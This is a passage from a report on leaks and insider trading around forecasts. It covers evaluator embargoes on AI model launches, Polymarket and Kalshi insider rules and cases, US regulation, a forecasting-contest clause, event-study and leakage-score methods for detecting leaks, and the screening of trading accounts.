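Suppose the evaluator discovers on 24 May that M can break into a widely used program. D and the program's maker need to know at once, and the government may too. The embargo should explicitly allow the evaluator to tell them. Publishing every detail immediately could help attackers before the maker has fixed the flaw, but any customers already testing M may need a warning before 29 May.

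The competition is no reason to delay that warning, because its forecasts locked on 22 May and publication can't affect them. If the evaluator had found the danger before the lock, the organiser would have had to close one question early, which is a small loss compared with leaving people exposed to an attack.

Developers have better arguments for some delay. Evaluators make mistakes, and a few days of checking can prevent a false alarm. A developer may also give less access to evaluators who can publish whatever they like. But if the report can't be released without the developer's approval, the developer can use the embargo to hold back a bad result. The Office for National Statistics' release policy rules out any opportunity, or even the appearance of one, to delay unfavourable figures for political reasons.

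An AI agreement could follow the same principle. D would have 48 hours to point out errors and confidential details, but could not change the publication date or block the score. If D refuses, the organiser can lock forecasts just before M's public release and have the evaluator test M afterwards. Nobody outside D would then need early access, but customers would be using M before they learned of any danger the evaluator found.

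## Rules that bar insiders from forecasting or trading

Even with an embargo, some of developer D's staff will know the answer early, so the organiser has to decide whether insiders may take part. The organiser can ban them, make them disclose their connection, let them forecast without ranking them, or treat them like everyone else. The best choice depends on whether the organiser mainly wants an accurate forecast or a fair test of skill.

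### Are insiders the point of a market?

In March 2026, eight new Polymarket accounts bet nearly $70,000 on a ceasefire between the US and Iran, and stood to make nearly $820,000. Tim Worstall argues in the Adam Smith Institute's *But, but, insider information is the very point of prediction markets* that such bets are nothing to worry about. He reasons that if a ceasefire is coming, oil prices will fall, and everyone is better off knowing sooner.

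Two law professors, Macey and Enriques (2026), make a more careful version of this argument in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*. Stock markets direct investment and hold people's retirement savings, but a prediction market mainly produces a price, which trading on better information usually makes more accurate. Macey and Enriques would let people trade on any information they obtained lawfully, but still punish those who betray a confidence.

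Mitts and Ofir object that insiders' profits come from ordinary traders, and that the information behind them is often stolen from a government or an employer. Insiders may also drive other people out of the market, as a simplified version of a standard trading model shows. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, one trader in ten knows the outcome, and the other nine buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, 55% of orders will be to buy Yes; if not, 45% will be. A dealer who receives a buy order should therefore raise their estimate of the probability to 55%, so they have to charge 55 cents to break even, and can likewise pay a seller only 45 cents.

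In this model, both sides of the dispute are right. Each uninformed trader now loses 5 cents per contract on average. An outsider whose research has raised their estimate from 50% to 53% can't trade profitably, so the price never reflects that research. But the insiders' trades do make the price more accurate. If the event is going to happen, 100 trades will typically include about ten more buys than sells, which is enough to move the price to about 88 cents, whereas it would stay at 50 without insiders.

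The argument for letting insiders trade fits real markets less well. Mitts and Ofir cite a Federal Reserve Board study from February 2026, which found that Kalshi's forecasts of US inflation and growth matched or beat those of professionals. The official inflation and growth figures are among the most closely guarded in the US, and the staff who calculate growth are barred from trading once they know part of the result. Markets can evidently be accurate with few insiders, at least when outsiders have plenty of public data.

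Insiders also have a reason to hide what they know, because they make less money if the price moves before they finish buying. The suspicious trades on the Iran strike came in the hours before it, so the public had little time to learn from them. Smaller bets may not move the price at all. *Kalshi Investigates Three Bets That Stood to Turn $173 Into $9,600* (Tupikova, 2026) describes three trades at 1 and 2 cents on Katie Zacharia, whom Donald Trump then named as White House press secretary. If the bettors had inside information, they took other traders' money while the public learned almost nothing from their trades.

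The evidence that insiders drive people away is also weak so far. Macey and Enriques report that trading on US-registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025, and that the number of contracts listed rose from about 220 in all of 2021 to more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone. Trading might have grown even faster without the scandals, but there is no sign that traders are leaving in large numbers.

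The two sides mostly agree about people who can influence the outcome. Macey and Enriques compare bets by such people to life insurance on a stranger, which the law does not recognise because it gives the buyer a reason to want the stranger dead. They argue that exchanges should not list contracts whose outcomes traders can influence, especially narrow contracts. By that test, an exchange should probably not list a contract on whether D will release model M by 30 June, since a manager could delay the launch by a day. An organiser could still ask the question in a contest without bets, where the manager would have less to gain.

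They worry less about people who push the price by trading, because they think this is usually self-defeating. Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold gives reason to doubt this for small markets, where prices recovered slowly.

### Choosing a rule

The case for barring insiders is stronger for an organiser who wants to measure skill than for a market. The table compares the four options.

| Rule | Effect on the public forecast | Effect on the ranking | Main weakness |
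|---|---|---|---|
| Ban insiders | Loses what they know | Fair if people obey | Hard to enforce |
| Require disclosure | Readers can judge who is informed | Insiders still win | The disclosure can reveal the secret |
| Allow them, unranked | Gains what they know, if they bother to forecast | Others can copy them | Little reason to take part |
| Allow them freely | Gains the most | Rewards access as well as skill | Rewards breaches of trust |

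If an engineer publicly discloses a job on D's launch team and raises their forecast from 60% to 99%, everyone can guess that the launch is close. Disclosures should therefore go privately to the organiser. Even if the engineer is left out of the ranking, ranked forecasters can copy the 99%. The organiser could hide insiders' forecasts until the question closes. The public would then not benefit from them early, but the organiser could compare them with the crowd's forecasts to see how much insiders had known, and use that to plan the next contest.

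### Polymarket and Kalshi

On 23 March 2026, Polymarket published rules against three kinds of insider trading. Traders may not use confidential information if doing so would breach a duty to someone else. They may not trade on a tip from a person who owed such a duty if they "know or have reason to know" that the person couldn't lawfully have traded on it (Polymarket, 2026). They also may not trade on any event they have enough authority or influence to affect.

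These rules would bar D's engineer, a friend the engineer tells, and the manager who can delay the launch. They would not bar someone who listened to a rehearsal from outside a stadium, because that person owes nobody a duty. The rules cover both Polymarket's small US exchange and its offshore site, where most of its trading happens, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026).

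Rules against insider trading are harder to enforce on offshore markets, where the public ledger shows wallets but not names. Polymarket has referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department, according to Tupikova (2026).

Kalshi announced its first two insider cases in February 2026. In one, a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast had bet on a contract about MrBeast's channel in August and September 2025 while working there. In the other, a candidate for governor of California had bet on his own candidacy. Kalshi made the candidate give up $246.36, fined him $2,000 and suspended him for five years, according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026).

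The financial penalty alone would be a weak deterrent. Someone who expects to make $246 from a bet, and to lose that profit plus $2,000 if caught, comes out ahead on average unless the chance of being caught is above 11%. For a politician, the publicity and the suspension probably matter more, but they may not have deterred everyone. Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets* describes notices that Kalshi published in April against three more candidates who had bet on their own campaigns, two of whom settled. The three may have placed their bets before the February announcement.

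Kalshi also tries to stop insiders before they trade. In March it announced software to block politicians, athletes and other relevant people from certain markets. Its head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, told ABC News (*'Survival is at stake'*, 2026) that Kalshi compares traders' names with official lists of paid campaign staff, and that this had prevented hundreds of cases. Kalshi says it opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many insiders it missed.

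Name-matching works for elections because US campaigns have to report whom they pay. There is no public list of the people who know when D will release M, so Kalshi would need D's help to block them, and D might not want to share the names of staff who know its secrets.

An exchange can also halt trading on a contract when it can't keep insiders out. Kalshi has paused contracts on what President Trump will say in public, which had raised concerns about insider trading, according to *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

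### Employers

Unlike an exchange, D can make a rule for everyone who works on M and dismiss people who break it. OpenAI dismissed an employee in February 2026 for bets based on its confidential information. Lawyers at Gibson Dunn warn in *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* that using such information in prediction markets can breach an employee's duty to the company. Kirui (2026) reports in *Polymarket Curbs Insider Bets* that major banks have begun adding prediction markets to their staff rules on insider trading.

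An AI company's policy should cover more than the company's own launches, because staff may learn a rival's plans from a shared supplier or a benchmark score from an outside evaluator. It should also cover contests that pay nothing, because an employee's 99% forecast can reveal a launch date.

A case involving the accounting firm KPMG suggests that contractors and advisers need the same rule. InternetUA's *Ставки на Polymarket принесли азартному гравцю $22 тис* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes 19 linked Polymarket accounts that bet on whether companies would beat earnings forecasts. The accounts won 41 of 42 bets on 18 companies that KPMG audited, but did much worse on companies with other auditors. They made only about $22,000. In September 2026, US authorities were reportedly preparing to charge a KPMG employee. KPMG said it had zero tolerance for trading on clients'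 non-public information.

### What US law covers

US insider-trading law developed around company shares. It bars company insiders from using secrets to trade the company's shares, because they owe a duty to its shareholders. Since *United States v. O'Hagan* in 1997, it has also barred outsiders from trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Mitts and Ofir point out that both rules apply only to securities, such as shares and bonds, and that most contracts on wars or economic figures probably aren't securities.

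Event contracts mainly fall under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives. Its Rule 180.1 prohibits fraud and deception in connection with commodity trades, including event contracts. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, by the lawyers Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), explains that the rule does not generally require traders to disclose what they know. A grain company, for example, can trade on what it knows about its own harvest. Trading on inside information generally becomes illegal only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source.

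D's engineer would probably break the rule by betting on M's launch, because the information belongs to D. D itself might not break it, because it would be using its own information, but its control over the launch date could make the bet manipulation. A stranger who overheard the date on a train would probably be free to trade. Levin and colleagues note that some platforms ban more than the law does, so someone can lose their account over a legal bet.

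Prosecutors can also use the general law against wire fraud, which is fraud by electronic communication. Mitts and Ofir see a difficulty after *United States v. Chastain*, a 2025 appeal over trading in digital art, because the information must have had commercial value to whoever it was taken from. A launch date probably has such value to an AI company, but the date of a military raid may have none to the army.

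In February 2026, after Kalshi disclosed its two cases, the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory on prediction markets. The division confirmed that the CFTC can act against people who trade on misappropriated information, make wash trades or manipulate prices. It also reminded exchanges of their own duty to keep records, watch for misconduct and enforce their rules, as Willkie Farr & Gallagher explain. The next month, the CFTC's new enforcement director called it "a myth" that insider trading law doesn't apply to these markets, according to *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026).

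The advisory created no new law, but cases soon followed. In April, prosecutors charged Van Dyke, the soldier who allegedly bet on the Maduro raid, in what Macey and Enriques call the first US criminal case over insider trading in a prediction market. The CFTC also filed a complaint against him, and in May it sued Spagnuolo, the Google engineer, who faced criminal charges as well. If the courts accept both men's argument that the law doesn't cover their bets, platforms and employers will have to take on more of the enforcement.

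### New rules and bills

From 29 January 2027, a new CFTC rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Exchanges can then check traders against lists of employees, but this won't identify an employee's friend who received a tip.

Representative Ritchie Torres has proposed a ban on trading by federal elected officials, political appointees and congressional staff who have relevant non-public information. Mitts and Ofir doubt that the ban would have prevented any of the cases they studied. It would not cover an AI company's employees, a foreign soldier or a celebrity's friends, and other laws already bind US military personnel. By 20 November 2026 neither chamber of Congress had passed it. A House committee passed a narrower bill on lawmakers' own bets in June by five votes to four, according to Ripon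 Advance's *Steil, Hinson pass their Stop Lawmakers from Predicting Act through committee* (2026).

The DEATH BETS Act passed the Senate on 19 November, the first prediction-market bill to pass either chamber of Congress, but still had to pass the House. Rather than restrict traders, it would ban contracts on war, terrorism, assassination, US military operations and individual deaths. This would remove the contracts behind the Maduro and Iran trades from US-regulated exchanges without anyone having to identify an insider, but it would not affect contracts on AI launches.

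Contracts on company results may fall under securities law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved yes-or-no options from the exchange operator Cboe on figures such as Apple's iPhone revenue and classed them as securities, but that decision covers only Cboe's products. In October, the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said the agency was watching similar contracts on prediction markets very closely and hinted at future cases, according to FintecDaily's *SEC警告预测市场* (2026). The SEC and the CFTC have been consulting since June on how to divide their jurisdiction. For now, bets on an AI company's revenue may face different rules from bets on its next model.

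### A clause for a forecasting contest

In a free contest, people enter forecasts without buying anything, so most of this trading law probably doesn't apply. The organiser has to rely on the contest's own terms. The following clause adapts Polymarket's three rules to a contest that measures skill.

> 1. Do not make or change a forecast if you have non-public information about the outcome that you got through a job, a contract, an official duty or a personal relationship. This also applies if someone gave you the information and you know, or should realise, that they got it in one of these ways.
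> 2. Do not forecast on a question if you can influence the outcome, the source that settles it or the organiser's ruling.
> 3. You may use anything that a member of the public could lawfully have found, even if nobody else has found it.
> 4. Before you forecast, tell the organiser privately if you work, or worked in the past year, for an organisation that the question names or for one that tests, audits or advises it.
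> 5. If you receive barred information after you have forecast, stop updating and tell the organiser within 24 hours, without revealing the information. Your last forecast will stand.
> 6. These rules apply to every account and AI system that you control.
> 7. If you break these rules, the organiser may remove you from the ranking and withhold your prize, and will publish its reasons.

Item 5 keeps the old forecast because cancelling it would let forecasters discard their bad predictions. Suppose a calibrated forecaster says 70% on many questions and later learns every answer from a friend. If reporting a tip cancelled the forecast, they could report only the tips that proved them wrong, which would improve their average Brier score from 0.21 to 0.09. Keeping the forecast is slightly unfair to an honest person who can no longer react to public news, but it removes the reason to report selectively.

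The organiser needs to check the identities and employers of only the 20 people in line for prizes. This takes much less work than checking thousands of entrants, and it covers the people who could gain most from cheating.

The clause would still miss most tips to friends. If the engineer tells a former classmate that M comes out on 10 June, the classmate has no visible connection to D and can truthfully leave item 4 blank. Someone who hears a vaguer hint, such as "don't book a holiday in early June", might not realise it came from an insider, and so would break no rule. Kalshi faces the same difficulty with the press secretary bets, since a name on an account doesn't show who the bettor had talked to.

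An insider can also cheat by leaving a forecast unchanged. Most forecasters gradually lower their probabilities as a deadline approaches without a launch. An engineer who forecast 60% in May and later learned the launch date can keep that forecast while everyone else drops to 30%, and will outscore them when M comes out. Item 5 requires the engineer to tell the organiser but lets the forecast stand. If the engineer says nothing, the organiser can't tell them apart from someone who forgot to update.

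## Testing for a leak with an event study

Insiders can break a ban without anyone noticing, so organisers also need a way to check afterwards whether an answer leaked. One possible sign is that the market price moved towards the right answer before the public could have known it. Prices move every day, though, so the organiser has to show that this movement was unusual. Economists do this with an event study, which compares price movements around an announcement with movements in normal times. This method needs only price records and the time of the news, so it works even when the traders are anonymous. An organiser without a market can use the crowd's median forecast instead, but the median barely moves when one insider updates, so the test will miss more leaks.

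### The method for shares

Suppose a company announces a merger on a Thursday afternoon. The researcher first determines when the news became public. If a newspaper reported the merger that morning, a price rise after the report was an ordinary reaction to public news. The researcher should determine the time before looking at the prices, to avoid choosing the one that gives the most striking result.

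The next step is to choose a quiet baseline period, such as 60 trading days ending two weeks before the news. The two-week gap keeps an early leak out of the baseline, where it would make large movements look normal. From the baseline, the researcher estimates how the share usually moves with the whole market. The abnormal return on day t is the part of the share's return that the market doesn't explain:

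$$AR_t = R_t - (\alpha + \beta R_{m,t})$$

Here R_t is the share's return, R_{m,t} is the market's return, and α and β come from the baseline. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises 1%, the share should rise 1.2%. If it rises 3%, its abnormal return is 1.8%.

The cumulative abnormal return adds these up over the n days before the news:

$$CAR = \sum_{t=1}^{n} AR_t$$

Let σ be the standard deviation of the daily abnormal returns in the baseline. If the days are independent, the total over n days normally has a standard deviation of σ√n, so the researcher calculates

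$$z = \frac{CAR}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

A z of 1 is ordinary, while a z above 3 is rare in normal times.

### The method for probabilities

Percentage returns work badly for contracts that pay one dollar or nothing. Changes in cents are no better, because a rise from 50 to 55 cents is routine, while a rise from 94 to 99 cents removes most of the remaining doubt. Log-odds handle this better:

$$\ell = \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

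By Bayes' rule, evidence of a given strength changes the log-odds by the same amount wherever the price starts. A rise from 50% to 55% is an increase of 0.20 in log-odds, and a rise from 94% to 99% is an increase of 1.84.

The formulas then follow the ones for shares:

$$a_t = (\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) - \mu, \qquad z = \frac{\sum a_t}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

μ is the change the researcher would expect on a day without news. It is often close to zero, but not for questions about whether something will happen by a deadline. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each day and 30 days remain, its probability falls from 26.0% to 23.8% over three uneventful days, a change of −0.12 in log-odds. A price that stays at 26% over those three days is therefore higher than the researcher should expect.

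Suppose a contract on whether developer D will release model M by 30 June trades at 22% on the evening of 6 June and at 65% on the evening of 9 June. D announces the release the next morning. The log-odds have risen from −1.266 to 0.619, or by 1.88. If the normal daily standard deviation is 0.15 and μ is small enough to ignore, then

$$z = \frac{1.88}{0.15\sqrt{3}} \approx 7.3$$

If price changes followed a normal distribution, a rise this large would happen by chance about twice in 10 trillion three-day periods.

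Log-odds exaggerate changes in very low and very high prices. A move from 1 cent to 2 cents is a change of 0.70 in log-odds, although it may reflect a single small trade. Researchers should probably leave out contracts below about 5 cents or above 95. In thinly traded markets, they should also use the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. Otherwise, the price can seem to jump from 20 to 24 cents just because a buyer traded after a seller.

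### Other explanations for the rise

The figure of two in 10 trillion is far too low, because market prices have fat tails, meaning that large moves happen much more often than they would under a normal distribution. Suppose three-day changes follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed alternative, with the same standard deviation. A rise of 7.3 standard deviations would then happen about once in 1,800 periods. An organiser who checked 100,000 three-day periods across many markets would expect to find more than 50 such rises even if nothing had leaked.

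A safer check is to compare the rise with actual price changes in similar launch markets. The organiser could take 500 three-day periods with no announcement from those markets and count how many had a rise of at least 1.88. If four did, a rise this large is unusual, but it still happens in 0.8% of periods with no announcement.

A public rumour could also explain the rise in M's price. If someone posted on 7 June that M was coming that week, other traders may have bought because of the post. The organiser should search news sites and social media for rumours posted during the days of the rise. Finding one doesn't clear D's staff, since one of them may have started it, but it means that later buyers could have acted without inside information.

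Good public research is harder to rule out. For example, an outsider may have noticed a change in D's documentation. Natural gas prices also drift before the official reports on gas inventories. *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) describes research that could predict this drift from public information, so the drift didn't require a leak.

An event study that dates the news too late can mistake the market's reaction to public news for a leak. Suppose M's price was 30% on the evening of 8 June, and a reporter published the launch date the next morning, a day before D's announcement. The rise from 30% to 65% then came after the news was public. The earlier rise from 22% to 30% is only 0.42 in log-odds over two days, or about two standard deviations, which is weak evidence of a leak.

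### Repeating the test over many events

A leak too small to detect in one launch may be detectable across many. Suppose D has released 25 models, and the price rose by an average of half a standard deviation before each release. To combine N independent events, the researcher adds their z values and divides by √N. Here that is 12.5 / 5 = 2.5, and a value that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Several contracts on the same launch should count as one event, since the same news moves them all.

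The researcher should choose the events by a rule, such as including every model D released over a two-year period. If the study includes only launches that drew complaints about suspicious trading, it will find suspicious trading.

Prices can drift without a leak even when the launches are chosen fairly. Suppose well-calibrated markets open at 50%, and public debate moves half of them to 60% and half to 40%. The ones at 60% are more likely to resolve Yes, so they make up 60% of the markets that do, and the average price of that group before the news is 52%. A researcher who looked only at these markets would see a two-point drift towards the right answer, although nobody had inside information. To allow for this, the researcher can run the same test on control markets that get similar amounts of public news but have few possible insiders.

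### Drift before US economic releases

Official statistics suit this method because agencies have published them at set times for years, and economists forecast them in advance. In *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (2017), Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues studied 30 regular US releases between January 2008 and March 2014. For each one, they calculated the surprise, the published figure minus the median forecast. They then tested whether the prices of stock and government bond futures had already moved in the direction the surprise implied.

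Twenty of the 30 releases moved the markets, and prices drifted before nine of these. The drift began about 30 minutes before the release and made up about 40% of the total price change on average. Before a typical positive surprise in an index of service businesses, for example, stock futures rose by 0.104%, out of a total rise of 0.167%. The monthly jobs figures had the largest effect on both markets, but prices did not drift before them. In data from 2003 to 2007, drift was negligible overall.

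The researchers ended each measurement five seconds before the release. Thomson Reuters, a news and data company, used to send one consumer survey to paying clients two seconds early, and trading on it would otherwise have looked like a leak. The researchers estimate that informed traders made roughly $95 million in stock futures and $89 million in bond futures over the six years.

Kurov and colleagues found some evidence that leaks caused the drift. It appeared in five of the seven market-moving releases from organisations outside the US government's security rules, but in only four of the 13 from organisations that followed those rules. With so few releases, a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. Both business indexes from the Institute for Supply Management showed drift, although the institute gave journalists no early access.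 Some traders may have collected their own data instead, and the researchers show that private data can predict some surprises.

The economists' forecasts were five days old on average, so later public news could have made some surprises predictable. But public news arriving gradually would probably have moved prices earlier, and prices showed no drift between three hours and 30 minutes before the releases. Late trading by people with better information is therefore a more likely explanation.

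### The Federal Reserve's lock-ups

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also gave journalists early access to its interest-rate decisions under embargo. Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016), in *Can information be locked up?*, examined 126 scheduled decisions between September 1997 and June 2013. They classed 25 as surprises because the announced rate differed by more than an eighth of a percentage point from the rate implied by market prices.

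The researchers first measured order imbalance rather than prices. Order imbalance is the volume of trades started by buyers minus the volume started by sellers, divided by the total volume. Someone who expects good news for shares will buy, so informed trading should tilt the imbalance in the direction of the coming surprise. The researchers compared each announcement day with the same time of day on up to 21 previous trading days. They could find no official document giving the length of the lock-up, so they assumed that journalists received each decision 30 minutes early.

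During those 30 minutes, the imbalance in stock futures was 8.4 to 9.4 percentage points higher before surprises than before other decisions, in a market where the typical imbalance is below one point. This difference did not appear in the half hour before the lock-up, which makes it less likely that the traders were simply good at predicting the Federal Reserve. The study also found no sign of informed trading before 189 releases each of the jobs, inflation and growth figures.

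The same study shows how much the release time matters. Prices rose by about 0.22% during the lock-up before a surprise when the researchers measured up to the scheduled release time. But news agencies had published the decisions about two and a half minutes early on average, and the price rise disappeared when the researchers used the actual times. The order imbalance shrank to between 5.8 and 8.0 points but remained statistically significant, so it is the better evidence of a leak.

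The result is based on only 25 surprises, and the effect appeared before the 19 that were good for shares but not before the six that were bad. Under another standard definition of a surprise, only four decisions qualified, and the effect was no longer significant. Bernile and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the information came from journalists or from someone inside the Federal Reserve. They estimated the total profit at between $4.5 million and $210.5 million. They got the lower figure by counting only the excess of buying over selling as informed, and the higher one by assuming that informed traders were on the right side of every trade.

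The lack of evidence before the other releases doesn't prove they were secure. The US publishes jobs, inflation and growth figures at 8:30 am, when trading in stock futures is thin and a large order would attract attention. Kurov and colleagues found drift before two of the growth releases, but only in bonds. An organiser who suspects a leak about M should therefore check every market where the information would have been valuable, such as contracts on other deadlines and on rival developers.

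### Britain before and after early access ended

These US studies compare different releases, which may differ in many ways besides their security. Britain provided a better test when its statistics office ended routine early access in July 2017, because researchers could compare the same releases before and after. Ministers and officials had previously received the figures 24 hours ahead. About 10 people had early access to the growth figures in 2006, rising to around 50 in 2015–2017, and more than 100 had early access to some releases.

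In *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022) compared the pound's movements against the dollar before and after the change, using data from 2012 to 2019. Six of the ten releases they studied moved the exchange rate. Four were official figures on retail sales, inflation, industrial production and growth, which officials had received early. The other two were private business surveys that nobody had received early.

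| Release | Early access until July 2017 | Share of the price change before publication, 2012 to June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Yes | 50% |
| Industrial production | Yes | 30% |
| Growth | Yes | No significant drift |
| Two private business surveys | No | No significant drift |

Retail sales also showed drift. The pound rose by about 0.10% before a typical positive surprise, out of a total rise of about 0.22%. Across the three releases with drift, an average of 42% of the total move came before the release.

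After early access ended, the drift before the four official releases fell by about 94%, and the pound reacted more strongly at publication. This is good evidence that much of the earlier drift came from people who had seen the figures early, because ending access should have made little difference if traders had merely been good at forecasting.

There is less evidence from after the change, only 30 publications of each release, so the researchers had to analyse the four releases together. The private surveys are also of limited use as controls because they had no drift before 2017 and so can't show whether drift was fading everywhere for some other reason.

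The drift became statistically clear only in the last 30 minutes, although officials had the figures a day ahead. Traders with a tip may wait until the market is busy and their orders attract less attention, or until there is less time for unrelated news to move the price against them. The start of a price movement is therefore a poor guide to when the information leaked.

Event studies may also have helped change the rules. Sancetta's university told REF, a British assessment of university research, that Wall Street Journal reporters had applied the method to Britain and Germany, and that the resulting articles led both countries' statistical offices to change their early-access policies. The university had an interest in claiming this influence, and British statisticians had been arguing against early access for years.

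### The Information Leakage Score

An event study measures how unusual the early movement was. The Information Leakage Score measures how much of the whole movement came early. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, defines it for a market that has resolved:

$$ILS = \frac{p_{\text{news}} - p_{\text{open}}}{\text{outcome} - p_{\text{open}}}$$

The score is the share of the distance from the opening price to the outcome that the price had covered when the news broke, with the outcome counted as 1 for Yes and 0 for No. A score of 0 means the price hadn't moved by then, and 1 means it had already reached the outcome. A market that opens at 20%, stands at 65% when the news breaks and resolves Yes scores 0.45 / 0.80, or 0.56. One that opens at 20%, has fallen to 8% when the news breaks and resolves No scores 0.12 / 0.20, or 0.60.

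Scores can't rise above 1 but can fall far below zero. If a market opens at 90%, drops to 40% before the news and then resolves Yes, its score is −5. A few scores like this can dominate the mean, so the median is safer.

Despite its name, the score can't separate leaked information from public information. If a set of calibrated markets all open at the same price, their average score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{news}})}{p_{\text{open}}(1-p_{\text{open}})}$$

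This is the share of the initial uncertainty that disappeared before the news, for whatever reason. For the markets that moved from 50% to 60% or 40% through public debate, this share is 0.01 / 0.25, or 0.04, even though nothing leaked. Nechepurenko expects scores near zero in an efficient market without private information, but that would happen only if no useful public information arrived between the opening and the news.

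The score also inflates small movements in markets that open close to the right answer. Polymarket ran a contract on whether the US politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would appear in newly released files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The contract opened at 94%, rose to 99.6% and resolved Yes. It scored 0.93, although the price had moved by less than six percentage points. Nechepurenko therefore recommends using the score only for markets that open between 10% and 90%.

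### Trying the score on Polymarket

In a pilot, Nechepurenko scored 725 political, regulatory and corporate markets in which insiders seemed plausible, along with 683 control markets, mostly on sports or on counts such as someone's number of posts. Nechepurenko had no reliable news times, so he assumed that the news broke 24 hours before each market resolved. The score was positive for 15.2% of the first group and 21.4% of the controls, so it did not distinguish the markets where leaks seemed more likely.

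Nechepurenko blames the assumed times, which often fell after the real news. This serious flaw should have raised the scores, because the calculation would have counted the public's reaction to the news as early movement. Moving the assumed time closer to the resolution should also have raised them, but the share of positive scores fell to zero when the assumed time was two hours or one hour before the resolution. Fewer markets had enough data for these tests, however.

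There may also be a mistake in the data or the calculations. One market in the pilot was on whether the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak would appear in the Epstein files. It opened at 17% and resolved Yes, so the formula can't give a score below about −0.20, but the pilot gives −4.241 with the news time set six hours before resolution.

The Barak market scored 0.57 with a news time taken from press reports. Even so, Nechepurenko does not treat it as a case of insider trading, partly because one long-established account did most of the early buying. Traders also disagreed about whether a photograph of Barak counted under the market's rules, and this disagreement moved the price sharply without any new facts.

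Most suspected insider bets on Polymarket are about whether something will happen by a deadline, which the original score doesn't cover. When such a market resolves Yes, *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) uses the price just before the public learned of the event. Nechepurenko tried this on 18 markets about the 2026 conflict between the US and Iran, but only one met all the requirements. Some of the others opened after the event, and most of the rest lacked price data.

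The remaining market was on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April. It opened at 25% and resolved Yes on 9 April. The price at the recorded start of the event on 3 April was 33.5%, which gave a score of 0.11, a mild movement towards the answer. Using the price one hour before resolution instead gave −0.33, a strong movement away from the answer, because the price had fallen to near zero after traders decided that the operation on 3 April didn't count.

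The largest test, *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026), started with 12,708 markets but could score only 88. Only 12 of those gave similar results when the event time was moved slightly. In a second check of 50 event dates, the two searches agreed on the exact day for 57.8%. They agreed much more often on military and corporate events (78.9%) than on formal regulatory decisions (35.7%), which often happen in several stages.

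Most of the 88 markets also had negative scores, partly because the price of a deadline contract falls while nothing happens. With the same 1% daily chance as before, a 30-day contract opens at 26.0%. If the event happens after 20 days, an accurate price just before the event is 9.6%, and the score is −0.22 even though nobody was misled. Nechepurenko corrects for this by measuring the early movement from the expected price instead of the opening price. The correction raised the median for recent formal regulatory decisions from −0.21 to −0.02, but left the median for recent regulatory announcements at about −0.8.

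Only one of 32 markets linked to publicly reported insider cases qualified for a score. That market, on US approval of Bitcoin funds, scored 0.01. An insider can make money without moving the price much, so a low score doesn't rule out a leak. All three papers are single-author preprints, and their results don't yet support using the score to accuse anyone.

An organiser can avoid many of these problems if, while the question is open, they save prices at least every hour and record the time of the first public report of the outcome to the minute, with a copy of the page. They can then run an event study without guessing when the news broke, and can check which accounts were trading if the price moved unusually early.

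## Finding suspicious accounts in trading records

Suppose that three days before developer D announces the launch of model M, two Polymarket accounts each buy $20,000 of contracts on D releasing M by 30 June. The first account is three years old, has traded in 400 markets and often bets that much. The second opened the day before its purchase and has never bet on anything else. The wallet that funded it also funded three other new accounts, which bought the same contract within an hour. The two purchases could move the price equally, so an event study can't distinguish them, but an investigator would look at the second account first.

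Records of individual trades provide evidence beyond the price: an account's age, the size and timing of its bets, how far it concentrates on one outcome, and whether it shares funding with other accounts. Each of these can have an innocent explanation. A newcomer may have joined because the event was in the news, and a shared funding address may belong to an exchange with thousands of customers.

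Outsiders can study accounts this way on Polymarket's public ledger, but not on Kalshi, which publishes its trades without identifying accounts across markets.

### A screen of all Polymarket markets

Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pair of one account and one market, because an insider may know about one event and nothing about the others. The score combined five criteria:

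- the size of the bet compared with other traders' bets
- its size compared with the same account's other bets
- its profitability
- how soon before the event the account placed it
- how far the account bet in one direction

The screen flagged 210,718 pairs, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million. The average profit was only about $680 per pair, so the typical flagged pair was probably very different from the famous cases. The study covered nearly 50,000 accounts, or more than four flagged pairs per account on average. Some of these pairs are probably related contracts on a single event, but skilled traders who do well in many markets would produce the same pattern.

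The win rate is hard to interpret because profitability was one of the criteria for flagging traders. Suppose traders with no information buy contracts at 50 cents, so that half of them win. If a winner is 2.3 times as likely as a loser to be flagged, about 70% of the flagged traders will be winners.

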